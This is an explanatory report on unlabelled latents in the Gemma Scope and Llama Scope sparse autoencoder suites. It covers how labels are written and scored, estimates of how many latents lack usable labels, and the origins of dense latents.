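# Latents Without Usable Labels in Gemma Scope and Llama Scope

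## What are Gemma Scope and Llama Scope, and how does a latent get a label?

Gemma Scope and Llama Scope are open collections of sparse autoencoders (SAEs), small neural networks that break a language model's internal activity into many separate units called latents. Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope in August 2024 for its Gemma 2 models, and the research group OpenMOSS released Llama Scope in October 2024 for Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. Each latent fires on some pieces of text and stays at zero on the rest. Most latents have a label, a short plain-English explanation that another language model wrote after reading texts on which the latent fires.

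Some latents in Gemma Scope and Llama Scope have no label that gives reliable information. Neuronpedia's *SAE Features*, a guide to the public website that hosts both collections, describes each latent as a "thing that the model knows". If that were right, a suite (a set of SAEs covering every layer of one model) would be a list of the model's concepts, with the labels as its entries. How much the latents without reliable labels weaken this idea depends on what those latents are.

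### From activations to latents

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vector then passes through a stack of layers, 26 in Gemma 2 2B and 42 in Gemma 2 9B. Each layer has an attention sublayer, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which processes each token's vector separately. Both read from the residual stream, the running vector for each token, and add their results to it.

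Single numbers in these vectors, and single neurons in the MLPs, rarely mean anything on their own. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a model represents more concepts than its vectors have dimensions by giving each concept a direction and letting the directions overlap slightly. This works as long as only a few concepts are present on any one token, but it also means that one neuron responds to many unrelated concepts. SAEs are an attempt to recover the directions.

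Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, describe an SAE by two equations. The encoder turns an activation $x$ into a list of latent values, and the decoder turns that list back into an approximation of $x$:

$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{enc}\,x + b_{enc})$$

$$\hat{x} = W_{dec}\,f(x) + b_{dec}$$

The list $f(x)$ is much longer than $x$. In Gemma 2 2B, the residual stream has 2,304 numbers per token, and the narrowest SAE has 16,384 latents. Each latent has an encoder direction, a row of $W_{enc}$ that determines when it fires, and a decoder direction, a column of $W_{dec}$ that it adds to the reconstruction. The two directions start out identical, but training can make them differ. Lieberum and colleagues call these learned directions "latents" to distinguish them from the concepts that the model itself may represent, which are commonly called "features".

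Training minimises a loss with two terms:

$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda\,\|f(x)\|_0$$

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second is $\lambda$ times the number of latents that fire on the token. The SAE's L0 is that number averaged over many tokens.

Early SAEs used ReLU as the activation function $\sigma$, which sets negative values to zero and leaves positive values unchanged. As Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) explain in *Jumping Ahead*, the encoder often computes a small positive value for a latent whose concept is absent, and ReLU lets it through. Training can push these values below zero by lowering the latent's bias, but this also lowers the latent's values when the concept is present, so the SAE underestimates how strongly it is present. JumpReLU instead gives each latent its own learned threshold $\theta$, leaving values above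 $\theta$ unchanged and setting everything below to zero.

TopK keeps the K largest values on each token and zeroes the others, without using thresholds. K therefore sets L0 directly, and the loss needs only the reconstruction term. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) used TopK to train an SAE with 16 million latents on GPT-4. TopK gives every token the same number of latents, however much there is to represent, whereas JumpReLU lets the number vary.

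A small example shows the parts working together. Take an activation of only two numbers, $x = (3.6,\ 2.1)$, and four latents with decoder directions (1, 0), (0.6, 0.8), (0, 1) and (−0.8, 0.6). Suppose the encoder computes the values 2.0, 2.5, 0.3 and −1.5 for them, every threshold is 0.5 and the decoder bias is zero. JumpReLU keeps the first two latents, and the decoder adds them up:

$$2.0 \times (1,\ 0) + 2.5 \times (0.6,\ 0.8) = (3.5,\ 2.0)$$

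The squared error is 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02. TopK with K = 2 gives the same result. ReLU would also keep the third latent active at 0.3, which would change the reconstruction to (3.5, 2.3) and raise the squared error to 0.05.

Thresholds are hard to train because a slight shift in $\theta$ changes nothing for almost every token, and so gives no gradient. Rajamanoharan and colleagues instead estimate the gradient of the average loss from the tokens whose values are close to the threshold. Training then raises $\theta$ when firings at the threshold reduce the reconstruction error by less than $\lambda$, and lowers it when they reduce the error by more. Every firing adds the same penalty to the loss, whichever latent fires, so a single latent can fire on half of all tokens if it reduces the error enough each time.

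### The three suites

Google DeepMind followed Gemma Scope with a second suite, Gemma Scope 2, for the newer Gemma 3 models.

| | Gemma Scope | Llama Scope | Gemma Scope 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release | August 2024 | October 2024 | December 2025 |
| Models | Gemma 2 2B and 9B; some layers of 27B | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma 3 270M, 1B, 4B, 12B and 27B |
| Widths | 16K to 1M | 32K and 128K | 16K and 262K on every layer; up to 1M on four layers |
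| Activation function | JumpReLU | TopK in training, then JumpReLU | JumpReLU |
| Control of L0 | Fixed price per firing | Choice of K | Penalty for missing a target L0 |

Lieberum and colleagues trained SAEs on the attention output, the MLP output and the post-MLP residual stream of every layer in Gemma 2 2B and 9B. For the 27B model, they covered the residual stream at three layers. The main release has more than 400 SAEs with more than 30 million latents in total. Most of these SAEs come in several versions with different L0, which brings the full count to more than 2,000 SAEs. The 16K-wide SAEs were trained on 4 billion tokens each, the 1M-wide ones on 16 billion and the rest on 8 billion, all excluding the special tokens that mark the start and end of a text. The project used more than a fifth as much computation as training GPT-3.

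The thirty million latents represent fewer than thirty million distinct concepts. Lieberum and colleagues expect many latents to overlap, and later work on Gemma 3 supports this. When McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, tried to build multi-layer models by joining SAEs from different layers, they kept picking up latents for roughly the same concept.

Llama Scope is smaller, with 256 SAEs covering every layer and sublayer of one model. OpenMOSS changed the TopK recipe by ranking latents by their value times the length of their decoder direction, which reflects how much each latent would contribute to the SAE's output. It also started training with a larger K and shrank it to the final value. After training, OpenMOSS converted the SAEs to JumpReLU by replacing the ranking with a threshold. Llama Scope and Gemma Scope therefore use the same activation function, but their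 latents were trained differently, which is useful for checking whether an odd latent comes from the model or from the SAE training.

For Gemma Scope 2, according to Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), the team stored about 110 petabytes of data and trained over 1 trillion parameters. McDougall and colleagues replaced the fixed price per firing with a quadratic penalty around a target $L^*$:

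$$\lambda\,\frac{2}{L^*}\,\big(\|f(x)\|_0 - L^*\big)^2$$

For Gemma Scope 2, Google DeepMind added a second penalty against latents that fire very often, and a Matryoshka loss, which trains each of several nested groups of latents to reconstruct the activation on its own. The team fine-tuned a version of each base-model SAE for the chat model, using Gemma's own answers to real user prompts. The release also includes transcoders, which are similar to SAEs but predict an MLP's output from its input. The first Gemma Scope had one set of these. By the time *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* came out, the team had already made fundamental SAE research a lower priority, and it offered the suite mainly as a tool for others.

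### Writing a label and testing it

People can't read through millions of latents, so labeling is automated. The method goes back to OpenAI's 2023 project *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, in which GPT-4 wrote and scored an explanation for each of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2. The vast majority of the explanations scored poorly. Just over 1,000 neurons had an explanation that scored at least 0.8, where 1 is perfect.

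In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025) built a cheaper version for SAEs. They ran it on Gemma Scope and on SAEs they had trained themselves for Llama 3.1 8B. They first ran the model over 10 million tokens of web text, in 256-token stretches, and recorded where each latent fired.

For each latent, Paulo and colleagues then select 40 passages of 32 tokens, mark the tokens on which it fires, list how strongly it fires there, and ask a language model (Llama 3.1 70B) to describe concisely what the passages have in common. When the model is given only the strongest firings, it tends to write a specific label that doesn't cover the weaker ones. Passages from the whole range of strengths lead to labels that cover more of the firings but are sometimes too broad to be informative. Paulo and colleagues expect the method to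 miss most patterns that stretch over more than 32 tokens.

The last step is to test the label. A scoring model gets the label, but not the latent's values, and predicts the latent's behaviour on further text. In OpenAI's original test, simulation, the scoring model guesses how strongly the latent fires on every token, and the score is the correlation between the guesses and the true values. Gao and colleagues point out a weakness in this test using a latent that fires at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". A label that covers every "stop" gets a high score, because the test mostly rewards predicting the true firings and does little to penalise false ones.

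Paulo and colleagues prefer tests that include plenty of text on which the latent is silent. In detection, the scoring model reads whole passages and decides which ones make the latent fire. McDougall and colleagues use a test of this type for Gemma Scope 2. In fuzzing, the passages come with some tokens highlighted, and the scoring model decides whether the highlights are in the right place. The version on Neuronpedia, Neuronpedia's *eleuther_fuzz*, uses 10 passages from each of ten bands of firing strength and 100 passages without any firing, in which the highlights fall on random tokens. The score is the average of two rates:

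$$\text{score} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\frac{TP}{P} + \frac{TN}{N}\right)$$

Here $TP/P$ is the share of real firings that the scoring model accepts, and $TN/N$ is the share of false ones that it rejects. If it accepts 80 of 100 real firings and rejects 70 of 100 false ones, the label scores 0.75. A worthless label scores about 0.5. This happens when the scoring model is only guessing, and also when the label is so broad that the model accepts everything, which makes $TP/P$ equal to 1 and $TN/N$ equal to 0.

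Two labels from Paulo and colleagues show how widely scores vary. One, for a latent on feminine third-person pronouns and nouns for women, scores 0.95 on detection and 0.88 on fuzzing. The other, for a latent in the first layer, covers proper and common nouns for people, places, ideas or concepts, which make up much of the language. It reads like a description, but it scores 0.68 on detection and 0.56 on fuzzing, where guessing would score about 0.5.

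These scores are imperfect. Across 81 labels, the rank correlation with human ratings was 0.69 for fuzzing, 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection. All three also test only whether a label describes when a latent fires, and some latents are easier to describe by their effect on the model's output. Paulo and colleagues found one in layer 32 of Gemma 2 9B. The texts that activate it have no simple pattern, and its detection score was 0.6, but turning it up makes the model write words related to reputation. A label for that effect would be easy to write and useful, so a usable label may describe either when a latent fires or what it does.

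### What Neuronpedia stores

Most people see these latents on Neuronpedia. Its *Introduction* describes the site as a public database and a set of free tools for interpretability research. The site's search covers more than 50 million latents and other vectors. A latent's page normally shows the texts on which it fires most strongly, its density (the share of tokens on which it fires), and the output tokens that its decoder direction makes more or less likely. Visitors can also test whether the latent fires on their own text. The page lists each label with the method and language model that produced it, and a score if anyone has tested it.

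Often nobody has tested whether a latent's label is accurate. Latent 2878 in a 16K-wide SAE at layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B has three labels on Neuronpedia, each from a different language model: "sequences of code or structured formatting elements", "Tokens preceding numbers and abbreviations" and "numbers and separators". In the phrase "page 47", the latent should fire on "page" according to the second label and on "47" according to the third. All three labels are unscored, although there were plenty of examples to learn from and test on. The latent fires on 2.1% of tokens, or roughly 100,000 times in Neuronpedia's sample of 4.7 million tokens.

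A Llama Scope latent from layer 17 has a single label, "various elements and attributes of software package documentation", also without a score. It fires on 0.005% of tokens, or about 160 times in a sample of 3.1 million. The label may be accurate, but a reader can't tell from the label alone, and "various elements and attributes" is little help in predicting when the latent fires.

Cost may explain part of this. Paulo and colleagues estimate that writing labels for 100,000 latents costs about 20 dollars and scoring them by fuzzing costs 676 dollars. Scoring them by simulation with the same model costs 3,600 dollars or more.

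A latent's label also depends on the labelling method. Both latents have a label from Neuronpedia's *oai_token-act-pair*, an adaptation of OpenAI's 2023 procedure that gives the explaining model tokens and firing strengths. Lin (2025), in *Circuit Tracer + New Auto-Interp Method*, acknowledges that automated labels are often wrong, and describes a newer method that also supplies the tokens a latent promotes and the tokens that come right after its strongest firings. The old method had labelled one Gemma Scope transcoder latent "citation numbers". The new method labelled it "say 8", because the next token was always the digit 8. Only the second label was useful for predicting what the model would write.

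A usable label, then, is one that lets a reader predict when a latent fires, or what it does, clearly better than chance. The unlabelled residue of a suite consists of the latents without one, whether or not Neuronpedia displays some text beside them. Four groups make up this residue, and a latent can belong to more than one:

- Dense latents fire on more than 10% of tokens, often with no obvious theme.
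- Latents for position and the start of a text respond to where a token stands more than to its meaning.
- Near-dead latents fire so rarely that an ordinary text sample yields too few examples to label them, and dead latents never fire.
- Diffuse latents fire at unremarkable rates, on texts that share no single describable pattern.

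## How many latents lack a usable label?

Nobody appears to have published a count of the latents without usable labels across all of Gemma Scope or Llama Scope. Researchers have instead tested samples, mostly from a few layers of one model. Between about a tenth and well over a third of the latents in these samples fail, depending on the test and the pass mark. The share is higher if latents that fire too rarely to test count as failures, and it also changes if latents are weighted by how often they fire.

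### Ratings from the strongest firings

The main figure for Llama Scope comes from the team that built it, He, Shu and colleagues, in *Llama Scope* (2024). They randomly sampled 128 latents from each of six SAEs, which had about 32,000 latents each. Three were TopK SAEs of the released type, from the residual stream at layers 7, 15 and 23. The other three were ReLU SAEs that the team trained on the same layers for comparison, so only half of the 768 sampled latents belong to Llama Scope.

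GPT-4o described each latent based on the 20 contexts where it fired most strongly, then rated the pattern from 1 to 5. A 5 meant a clear pattern without exceptions, a 3 meant a clear overall pattern with quite a few exceptions, and a 2 meant a broad theme without structure. About 10% of the latents got a 1, which meant no discernible pattern. Zhengfu He and colleagues examined some of the latents by hand and found about the same share. The sampling error for the 384 latents of the released type is about three percentage points either way, so an SAE with 32,768 latents would have roughly 2,300 to 4,300 without a pattern.

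This figure probably underestimates how many latents lack a usable label. GPT-4o rated the same contexts it had used to write the description, and He et al. did not test the descriptions on other text. Latents with only a broad theme passed, although a label for such a theme may predict when the latent fires barely better than chance.

The strongest contexts also leave out most of what a latent does. A latent that fires on 1% of tokens fires 10,000 times per million, and the 20 strongest contexts reveal little about the rest. If it fires strongly on one subject and weakly on many others, it will seem to respond only to the first. He et al. acknowledge this limitation but note that TopK and JumpReLU remove many weak firings, which should make the problem smaller than in older SAEs.

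Paulo and colleagues found that, for an SAE from Gemma Scope, labels based only on the strongest firings had a median fuzzing score of 0.73, compared with 0.77 for labels based on passages from all ten bands of firing strength.

For single latents, the gap can be much larger. The strongest passages of one latent shared the theme of a buffer, something that separates or protects. A label for this theme scored 0.80 on fuzzing and 0.74 on detection. Passages from the whole range of activation strengths also contained "buff", "buffs" and "Buffy", and a label that covered these words scored 0.95 on fuzzing and 0.93 on detection.

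The opposite happened with another latent, whose strongest passages were about food and leftovers. The label based on those passages scored 0.89 on both fuzzing and detection. When the labelling model was given passages from the whole range, it missed the theme and described words near prepositions and articles. That label scored 0.57 on fuzzing and 0.54 on detection, close to guessing. Whether this latent has a usable label therefore depends on which examples the labelling model was given.

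### Human ratings and simulated firings for Gemma Scope

Lieberum and colleagues reproduced two interpretability charts from the JumpReLU study by Rajamanoharan and colleagues instead of running a new test for Gemma Scope. The study covered some of the SAEs in the suite and compared JumpReLU with TopK and with Gated SAEs, an earlier design in which a separate gate decides which latents fire. All the SAEs in the study had about 131,000 latents and came from layers 9, 20 and 31 of Gemma 2 9B.

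In the human part of the study, five raters each judged one latent from each of 81 SAEs, which gave 405 ratings, 135 of them for JumpReLU. The raters saw examples from the whole range of firing strengths and answered "Yes", "Maybe" or "No" when asked whether the latent was mostly monosemantic, meaning that it responds to one thing. Rajamanoharan and colleagues show the share of each answer in a chart but give no percentages in the text. They conclude that the three designs are about equally interpretable.

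Exact percentages would still give only a rough estimate. A share based on 135 latents has a margin of error of up to eight percentage points, and the sample combines SAEs with an L0 near 20, 75 and 150. A "No" also doesn't always mean that a latent lacks a usable label. A latent that responds to two clearly different things is not monosemantic, but a label can name both.

The automated part was much larger, covering 1,000 latents from each of 154 SAEs. For each latent, Gemini Flash, one of Google's smaller language models, read passages marked with the latent's firing strengths on a scale from 0 to 10 and wrote a label. It then scored the label by simulation on the same passages, so a label that fits only those passages can score well.

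Rajamanoharan and colleagues ran the same procedure on an SAE with random weights. It scored far below the trained SAEs but clearly above zero, so a positive score alone does not indicate a usable label. The study again gives the averages only in a chart. Scores varied widely within each design and were lowest at layer 20 and for attention outputs, so a result from one layer or site may not hold for the whole suite. Neither part of the study included Gemma 2 2B.

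### From scores to a share

Paulo and colleagues published the numbers behind their scores. Their main test set had more than 500 latents, and they scored each label on 100 passages where its latent fired and 100 where it didn't. The table gives the median score, followed by the range containing the middle half of the scores.

| | Fuzzing | Detection |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, 131K latents | 0.76 (0.67–0.86) | 0.74 (0.63–0.85) |
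| Gemma 2 9B, 16K latents | 0.73 (0.63–0.83) | 0.70 (0.59–0.79) |
| Neurons of Gemma 2 9B, 32 most active per token | 0.62 (0.54–0.70) | 0.59 (0.53–0.64) |
| SAE with random weights | 0.55 (0.50–0.60) | 0.54 (0.50–0.59) |
| Random labels | 0.51 (0.45–0.57) | 0.51 (0.45–0.58) |

Typical latents score well above random labels, but the two distributions overlap. A quarter of the latents in the 16K-wide SAEs score below 0.59 on detection, while a quarter of the random labels score above 0.58. The number of latents without a usable label therefore depends on the cutoff score.

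The medians and quartiles allow a rough estimate if the scores approximately follow a bell curve. With a pass mark of 0.60, about 19% of the 16K-wide latents fail on fuzzing and 27% on detection. This mark is lenient, because 16 to 19% of random labels would also pass. At 0.65, only 6 to 9% of random labels pass, but 29% of the latents fail on fuzzing and 38% on detection. For the 131K-wide SAEs, the same marks give failure rates from 12 to 29%.

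The choice of test matters as much as the pass mark. Paulo and colleagues describe a label for verbs that link a subject to additional information, such as "is". It scored 0.90 on fuzzing, where the scoring model only had to recognise that the highlighted words were such verbs, but 0.43 on detection, because many passages where the latent doesn't fire also contain these verbs. A label for web addresses with query parameters scored 0.97 on fuzzing but only 0.19 on simulation, where the scoring model had to work out which parts of each address made the latent fire. The scoring model also matters. When Paulo and colleagues kept the labels but switched the scoring model from Llama 3.1 70B to the 8B version, the median fuzzing score fell from 0.76 to 0.70.

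Writing better labels does not seem to fix the low scores, at least with this set-up. Paulo and colleagues had people write labels for 100 latents, which scored 0.75 on fuzzing and 0.74 on detection, almost exactly the same as the labels from Llama 3.1 70B. So the low scores must come mostly from the latents themselves, the short passages or the scoring model.

Some of the latents that fail these tests may still have a usable label for what they do. At layer 32 of Gemma 2 9B, Paulo and colleagues found a slight negative correlation between a latent's fuzzing score and how well a label could describe its effect on the model's output. Counts based only on when latents fire therefore overstate the number without a usable label by some amount. However, *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) reports similar scores for both kinds of model,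 so a good score doesn't prove that a latent matches anything the model has learned.

All these estimates come from samples, but a full count is feasible. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025) labelled every latent in two SAEs of 32,768 latents each and gave each one a detection score, though neither SAE was from Gemma Scope or Llama Scope. Paulo and colleagues have released labels for several sets of SAEs on Gemma 2 9B. At the prices in their cost estimate, labelling and fuzzing would cost about $114 for one 16K-wide SAE and about $209,000 for the 30 million latents in the main Gemma Scope release.

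### Latents left out before scoring

Testing a label requires passages on which the latent fires, so averages usually exclude the rarest latents. In a footnote to a March 2025 progress update from Google DeepMind's interpretability team, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues mention that the team's earlier studies used a low-frequency cutoff because some latents had too little data, but they don't give its value. Those studies presumably include the one behind the two Gemma Scope charts. If so, the charts describe only the latents that fire often enough to test.

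In their test of how latents affect the output, Paulo and colleagues removed every latent that fired on fewer than 200 of 10 million tokens. Their fuzzing and detection tests have a similar built-in limit, since each test needs 100 passages in which the latent fires.

*Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) also discarded latents. Its labelling test follows the one in SAEBench, a set of standard tests for SAEs, and needs each latent to have firings besides its strongest ones. The paper dropped latents that had none, and collected more than 100 candidates per group so that 100 would remain. Its reported averages cover only the latents that remained.

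SAEBench scores also differ from those in the table above. According to *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025), the SAEBench score is the share of passages for which a language model correctly predicts whether the latent fires. This share depends on how many of the passages make the latent fire. If a latent is silent in 70% of them, a model that always predicts "silent" scores 0.70 without using the label. The same predictions would score 0.50 in the balanced tests of Paulo and colleagues.

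Leaving out rare latents can reverse a comparison between SAEs. In the text that Paulo and colleagues used, about 30% of the latents in the 131K-wide SAEs fired no more than 200 times, against about 10% in the 16K-wide ones. Suppose that the scored samples contained none of these latents, and take a detection score of 0.60 as the pass mark. Among the latents with enough data, the wider SAEs do better, with about 20% failing against 27%. If the rare latents count as unlabelled, the shares become:

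$$\text{131K: } 0.30 + 0.70 \times 0.20 = 0.44$$

$$\text{16K: } 0.10 + 0.90 \times 0.27 = 0.34$$

Now the wider SAEs do worse. The result also depends on the text. On a dataset closer to the SAEs' training data, only 15% of the latents in the 131K-wide SAEs were this rare, and the first sum would then give 0.32. Many rare latents may have a clear pattern that a larger sample would reveal, so the higher figures count latents without labels and don't show whether those latents could be labelled. He et al. do not mention whether their sample for Llama Scope excluded latents that hardly ever fire.

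### Counting latents or counting firings

All the shares so far treat every latent equally, whether it fires on half of all tokens or on one in a million. Callum McDougall, in his part of the update by Smith and colleagues, argues that this can be misleading. Someone who gives the model a text and looks at the active latents will meet the frequent ones again and again, and an uninterpretable latent does more damage there than among the rare ones. McDougall recommends reporting an average weighted by frequency alongside the usual one. For $M$ latents with scores $s_i$ and densities $p_i$, the two averages are:

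$$\bar{s}_{\text{uniform}} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} s_i$$

$$\bar{s}_{\text{weighted}} = \frac{\sum_{i} p_i\, s_i}{\sum_{i} p_i}$$

The sum of all densities is the SAE's L0, so the weighted average is the expected score of a firing picked at random.

McDougall illustrates the difference with an SAE constructed to mislead. Most of its latents each respond to one bigram (a pair of neighbouring tokens) and are very easy to label. Another $N$ latents, where $N$ is the number of dimensions in the activation, reconstruct everything else and have no clear meaning.

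For Gemma 2 2B, $N$ would be 2,304. Suppose that the SAE has 1,048,576 latents, that the bigram latents score 1, and that the other 2,304 score 0 and fire on every token. The uniform average is then 0.998. But at most one bigram latent fires on each token, along with all 2,304 of the others, so the weighted average is about 0.0004. Nobody would release an SAE with such a high L0, but the problem could not be detected from the uniform average alone.

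The uniform and weighted averages also diverge in real SAEs. Smith and colleagues trained SAEs with 131K latents on layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. They had a language model use each label to predict the latent's peak firing strength in each passage, then scored the label by the rank correlation between the predicted and true values. The uniform averages showed no clear pattern, but the weighted averages fell for nearly all types of SAE as L0 rose. At every L0, latents that fired more often tended to score lower. A uniform average therefore probably overstates how many of the latents active on a typical token have a usable label.

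Dense latents show how far apart the two ways of counting can be. At layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, found 21 dense latents that promote or suppress tokens with a particular first letter. These made up 20% of all dense latents in the SAE, which puts the total at about 105. In an SAE with 16,384 latents, that is 0.6% of the dictionary. Each of them fires on more than 10% of tokens, however, so together they supply at least 10.5 of the latents active on an average token:

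$$105 \times 0.10 = 10.5$$

The true number is probably higher. Sun and colleagues list densities for dense first-letter latents, seven of which fire on 11 to 16% of tokens, with an average of 14%. Other dense latents fire on more than 30%. The share of all firings that these latents account for depends on the SAE's L0, which Google DeepMind put in the name of each released version. The table shows the share for two possible values of L0.

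| Average density of the 105 latents | Active per token | Share of firings at L0 = 75 | Share of firings at L0 = 150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (the minimum) | 10.5 | 14% | 7% |
| 14% | 14.7 | 20% | 10% |
| 20% | 21 | 28% | 14% |

Sun and colleagues explained some of the dense latents in Gemma 2 2B, but fewer than half. If half of the 105 dense latents had no usable label, they would make up only 0.3% of the dictionary, but at least five of them would be active on an average token.

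Layer 25 is the last layer of Gemma 2 2B, and Sun and colleagues found more dense latents in the last two layers than in the middle ones. In their SAEs for Gemma 2 9B, Rajamanoharan and colleagues found that fewer than 0.06% of latents were dense, a tenth of the share at layer 25 of the smaller model. The counts can still be similar, because each of these SAEs has 131,072 latents and could therefore have up to 78 dense ones. The wider dictionary accounts for most of the difference in the percentages.

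For Llama Scope, He and colleagues aimed to keep dense latents, which fire on more than 10% of tokens, below 2% of the dictionary. In a 32K-wide SAE, 2% is about 655 latents, which would together fire more than 65 times per token on average. The SAEs have an L0 of 50, so each can have at most 500 dense latents, or 1.5% of its dictionary. Every 32K-wide SAE in Llama Scope therefore meets the target, even if dense latents supply nearly all of its firings.

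## Do dense latents come from the model or from the training method?

Both the model and the training method seem to contribute. The model carries some signals on a large share of tokens, and SAEs trained from different random initializations put their dense latents in the same part of the residual stream. The training method affects how many latents share those signals, each latent's direction and how often it fires. Google DeepMind has trained SAEs in which no latent fires on more than 10% of tokens, but nobody appears to have checked whether these SAEs represent the same signals more clearly or only spread them over more latents.

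### Why an L0 penalty leaves room for dense latents

An SAE's average L0 is the sum of the densities $\omega_i$ of its $M$ latents:

$$\text{average L0} = \sum_{i=1}^{M} \omega_i$$

Smith and colleagues attribute dense latents to the L0 penalty, which limits only the sum of the latents' firing rates. That sum can be the same whether every latent fires rarely or a few fire very often and the rest fire less.

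Take 1,000 latents that each fire on 2% of tokens. Their average L0 is 20, so the penalty is 20λ. Now let 20 of them fire on 50% of tokens and the other 980 on about 1.02%:

$$20 \times 0.50 + 980 \times 0.0102 \approx 10 + 10 = 20$$

The penalty is still 20λ, so training will favour whichever arrangement reconstructs the activations better. Similarly, TopK in Llama Scope fixes the number of active latents at 50 per token but doesn't limit how often any one latent is active.

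A comparison by Rajamanoharan and colleagues supports this account. On the same layers of Gemma 2 9B, JumpReLU and TopK SAEs tended to have more dense latents than Gated SAEs. The penalty for Gated SAEs adds up the sizes of the latent values instead of counting the latents that fire. Since the model was the same, the difference must come from the training method. It may not come from the penalty alone, because Gated SAEs also have a different architecture.

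To discourage dense latents directly, Smith and colleagues replaced the L0 penalty with a quadratic-frequency penalty:

$$\lambda \sum_{i=1}^{M} \omega_i \left(1 + \frac{\omega_i}{\omega_0}\right)$$

Here $\omega_i$ is the latent's frequency in the current training batch, and $\omega_0$ is a frequency scale that the researcher chooses. For latents that fire much less often than $\omega_0$, the penalty is almost the same as before. At $\omega_0$ it is twice as high, and well above $\omega_0$ it grows with the square of the frequency. With $\omega_0 = 0.1$, the even arrangement in the example costs

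$$1000 \times 0.02 \times (1 + 0.2) = 24$$

times λ, and the uneven one costs

$$20 \times 0.50 \times (1 + 5) + 980 \times 0.0102 \times (1 + 0.102) \approx 60 + 11 = 71$$

times λ. A smaller frequency scale widens the gap:

| | L0 penalty | Quadratic, $\omega_0 = 0.1$ | Quadratic, $\omega_0 = 0.01$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 latents at 2% | 20λ | 24λ | 60λ |
| 20 latents at 50%, 980 at 1.02% | 20λ | 71λ | 530λ |

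The quadratic penalty also changes how much one more firing adds to the loss. Under the L0 penalty, it adds λ for every latent. Under the quadratic penalty, it adds λ(1 + 2ω/ω₀), which is 11λ for a latent that fires on half of all tokens and 1.2λ for one that fires on 1%. The dense latent therefore has to reduce the reconstruction error about nine times as much per firing as the rarer one to lower the total loss.

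Smith and colleagues also considered penalizing only the squared frequencies. This would barely penalize very rare latents, and the frequencies would bunch around the average. Keeping the linear term avoids this.

### SAEs trained without the dense subspace

The L0 argument explains why training allows dense latents, but not what they represent or why they appear in only some directions. Sun and colleagues tested whether dense latents depend on something specific in the residual stream.

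Sun and colleagues trained a TopK SAE on layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B. They then set the part of each activation in the subspace spanned by the SAE's dense latents to zero and trained a new SAE on what was left. For comparison, they trained another SAE after removing the subspace spanned by an equal number of non-dense latents. They ran the experiment with SAEs of 16,384 and 32,768 latents and measured the densities on 100 million tokens.

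A new SAE learned almost no dense latents when the dense subspace was removed, but it still learned many when the non-dense latents' subspace was removed instead. If the fixed total were enough to produce dense latents, training should have made new ones from the remaining directions in the first case. Dense latents therefore depend on particular directions in the model's activations.

The comparison matches the number of latents, but the dense ones probably account for much more of the variance in the activations because they are active on so many tokens. Training minimises squared error, so it may produce dense latents wherever there is large variation across many tokens. Removing that variation would then prevent dense latents whether or not the model uses it. A stricter control would remove non-dense directions with the same total variance. The experiment also covers only the last layer,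 where dense latents are more common than in the middle of the model, and it uses TopK SAEs instead of Gemma Scope's JumpReLU SAEs.

The Gemma Scope SAEs provide some separate evidence that dense latents come from the model. Google DeepMind trained a different SAE for each layer. For each SAE, Sun and colleagues took the subspace spanned by the dense latents, which fire on more than 20% of tokens, and measured the angles between these subspaces. An angle of 0° means that two subspaces largely overlap, and 90° means that they have little in common. The angles were small among layers 0 to 4 and among layers 10 to 22. For randomly chosen non-dense latents, the angles were close to 90° between all layers. Separately trained SAEs thus had similar dense directions in nearby layers, which would be unlikely if the directions were accidents of training.

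Sun and colleagues also tracked the number of dense latents during training. It stabilized within about the first 100,000 steps, which they interpret as a sign of consistent structure in the residual stream. This rules out that longer training would remove the dense latents. But the L0 budget applies throughout training, so the number could stabilize in the same way if the training method caused the density.

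Some latents seem to cross the threshold of firing on 10% of tokens by chance. In the first five layers of Gemma 2 2B, the share of latents above 5% or 10% rises sharply in places, while the share above 20% or 30% does not. Sun and colleagues attribute these spikes to variability in SAE training. A latent that fires on 12% of tokens is therefore weaker evidence of a dense signal in the model than one that fires on 40%.

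### Why dense latents come in opposite pairs

Many dense latents belong to an antipodal pair, two latents with nearly opposite directions that together represent the two ends of one line. The SAE uses two latents because a latent's value can't be negative. Suppose the model stores a quantity along a direction $d$, with a value of 3 on one token and −2 on another. A latent with direction $d$ can represent $3d$ on the first token but can't represent $-2d$ on the second. For that, the SAE needs another latent with direction $-d$ and a value of 2.

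Sun and colleagues measure this with an antipodality score. For latent $i$, they compare its encoder and decoder directions with those of every other latent $j$ and take the highest product of the two cosine similarities:

$$s_i = \max_{j \neq i}\ \cos\!\big(W_{enc}^{(i)},\, W_{enc}^{(j)}\big) \cdot \cos\!\big(W_{dec}^{(i)},\, W_{dec}^{(j)}\big)$$

A cosine similarity of 1 means two directions are the same, 0 means they are perpendicular, and −1 means they are opposite. If a latent has similarities of −0.96 and −0.95 with its partner, their product is 0.91. Similarities of 0.10 and −0.05 with an unrelated latent would give a product of −0.005. The latent's score is then 0.91.

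Two near-duplicates with similarities of 0.96 and 0.95 would also score 0.91, so the score alone doesn't distinguish opposites from near-duplicates. Sun and colleagues checked the signs and found that scores were close to 1 only when both similarities were close to −1.

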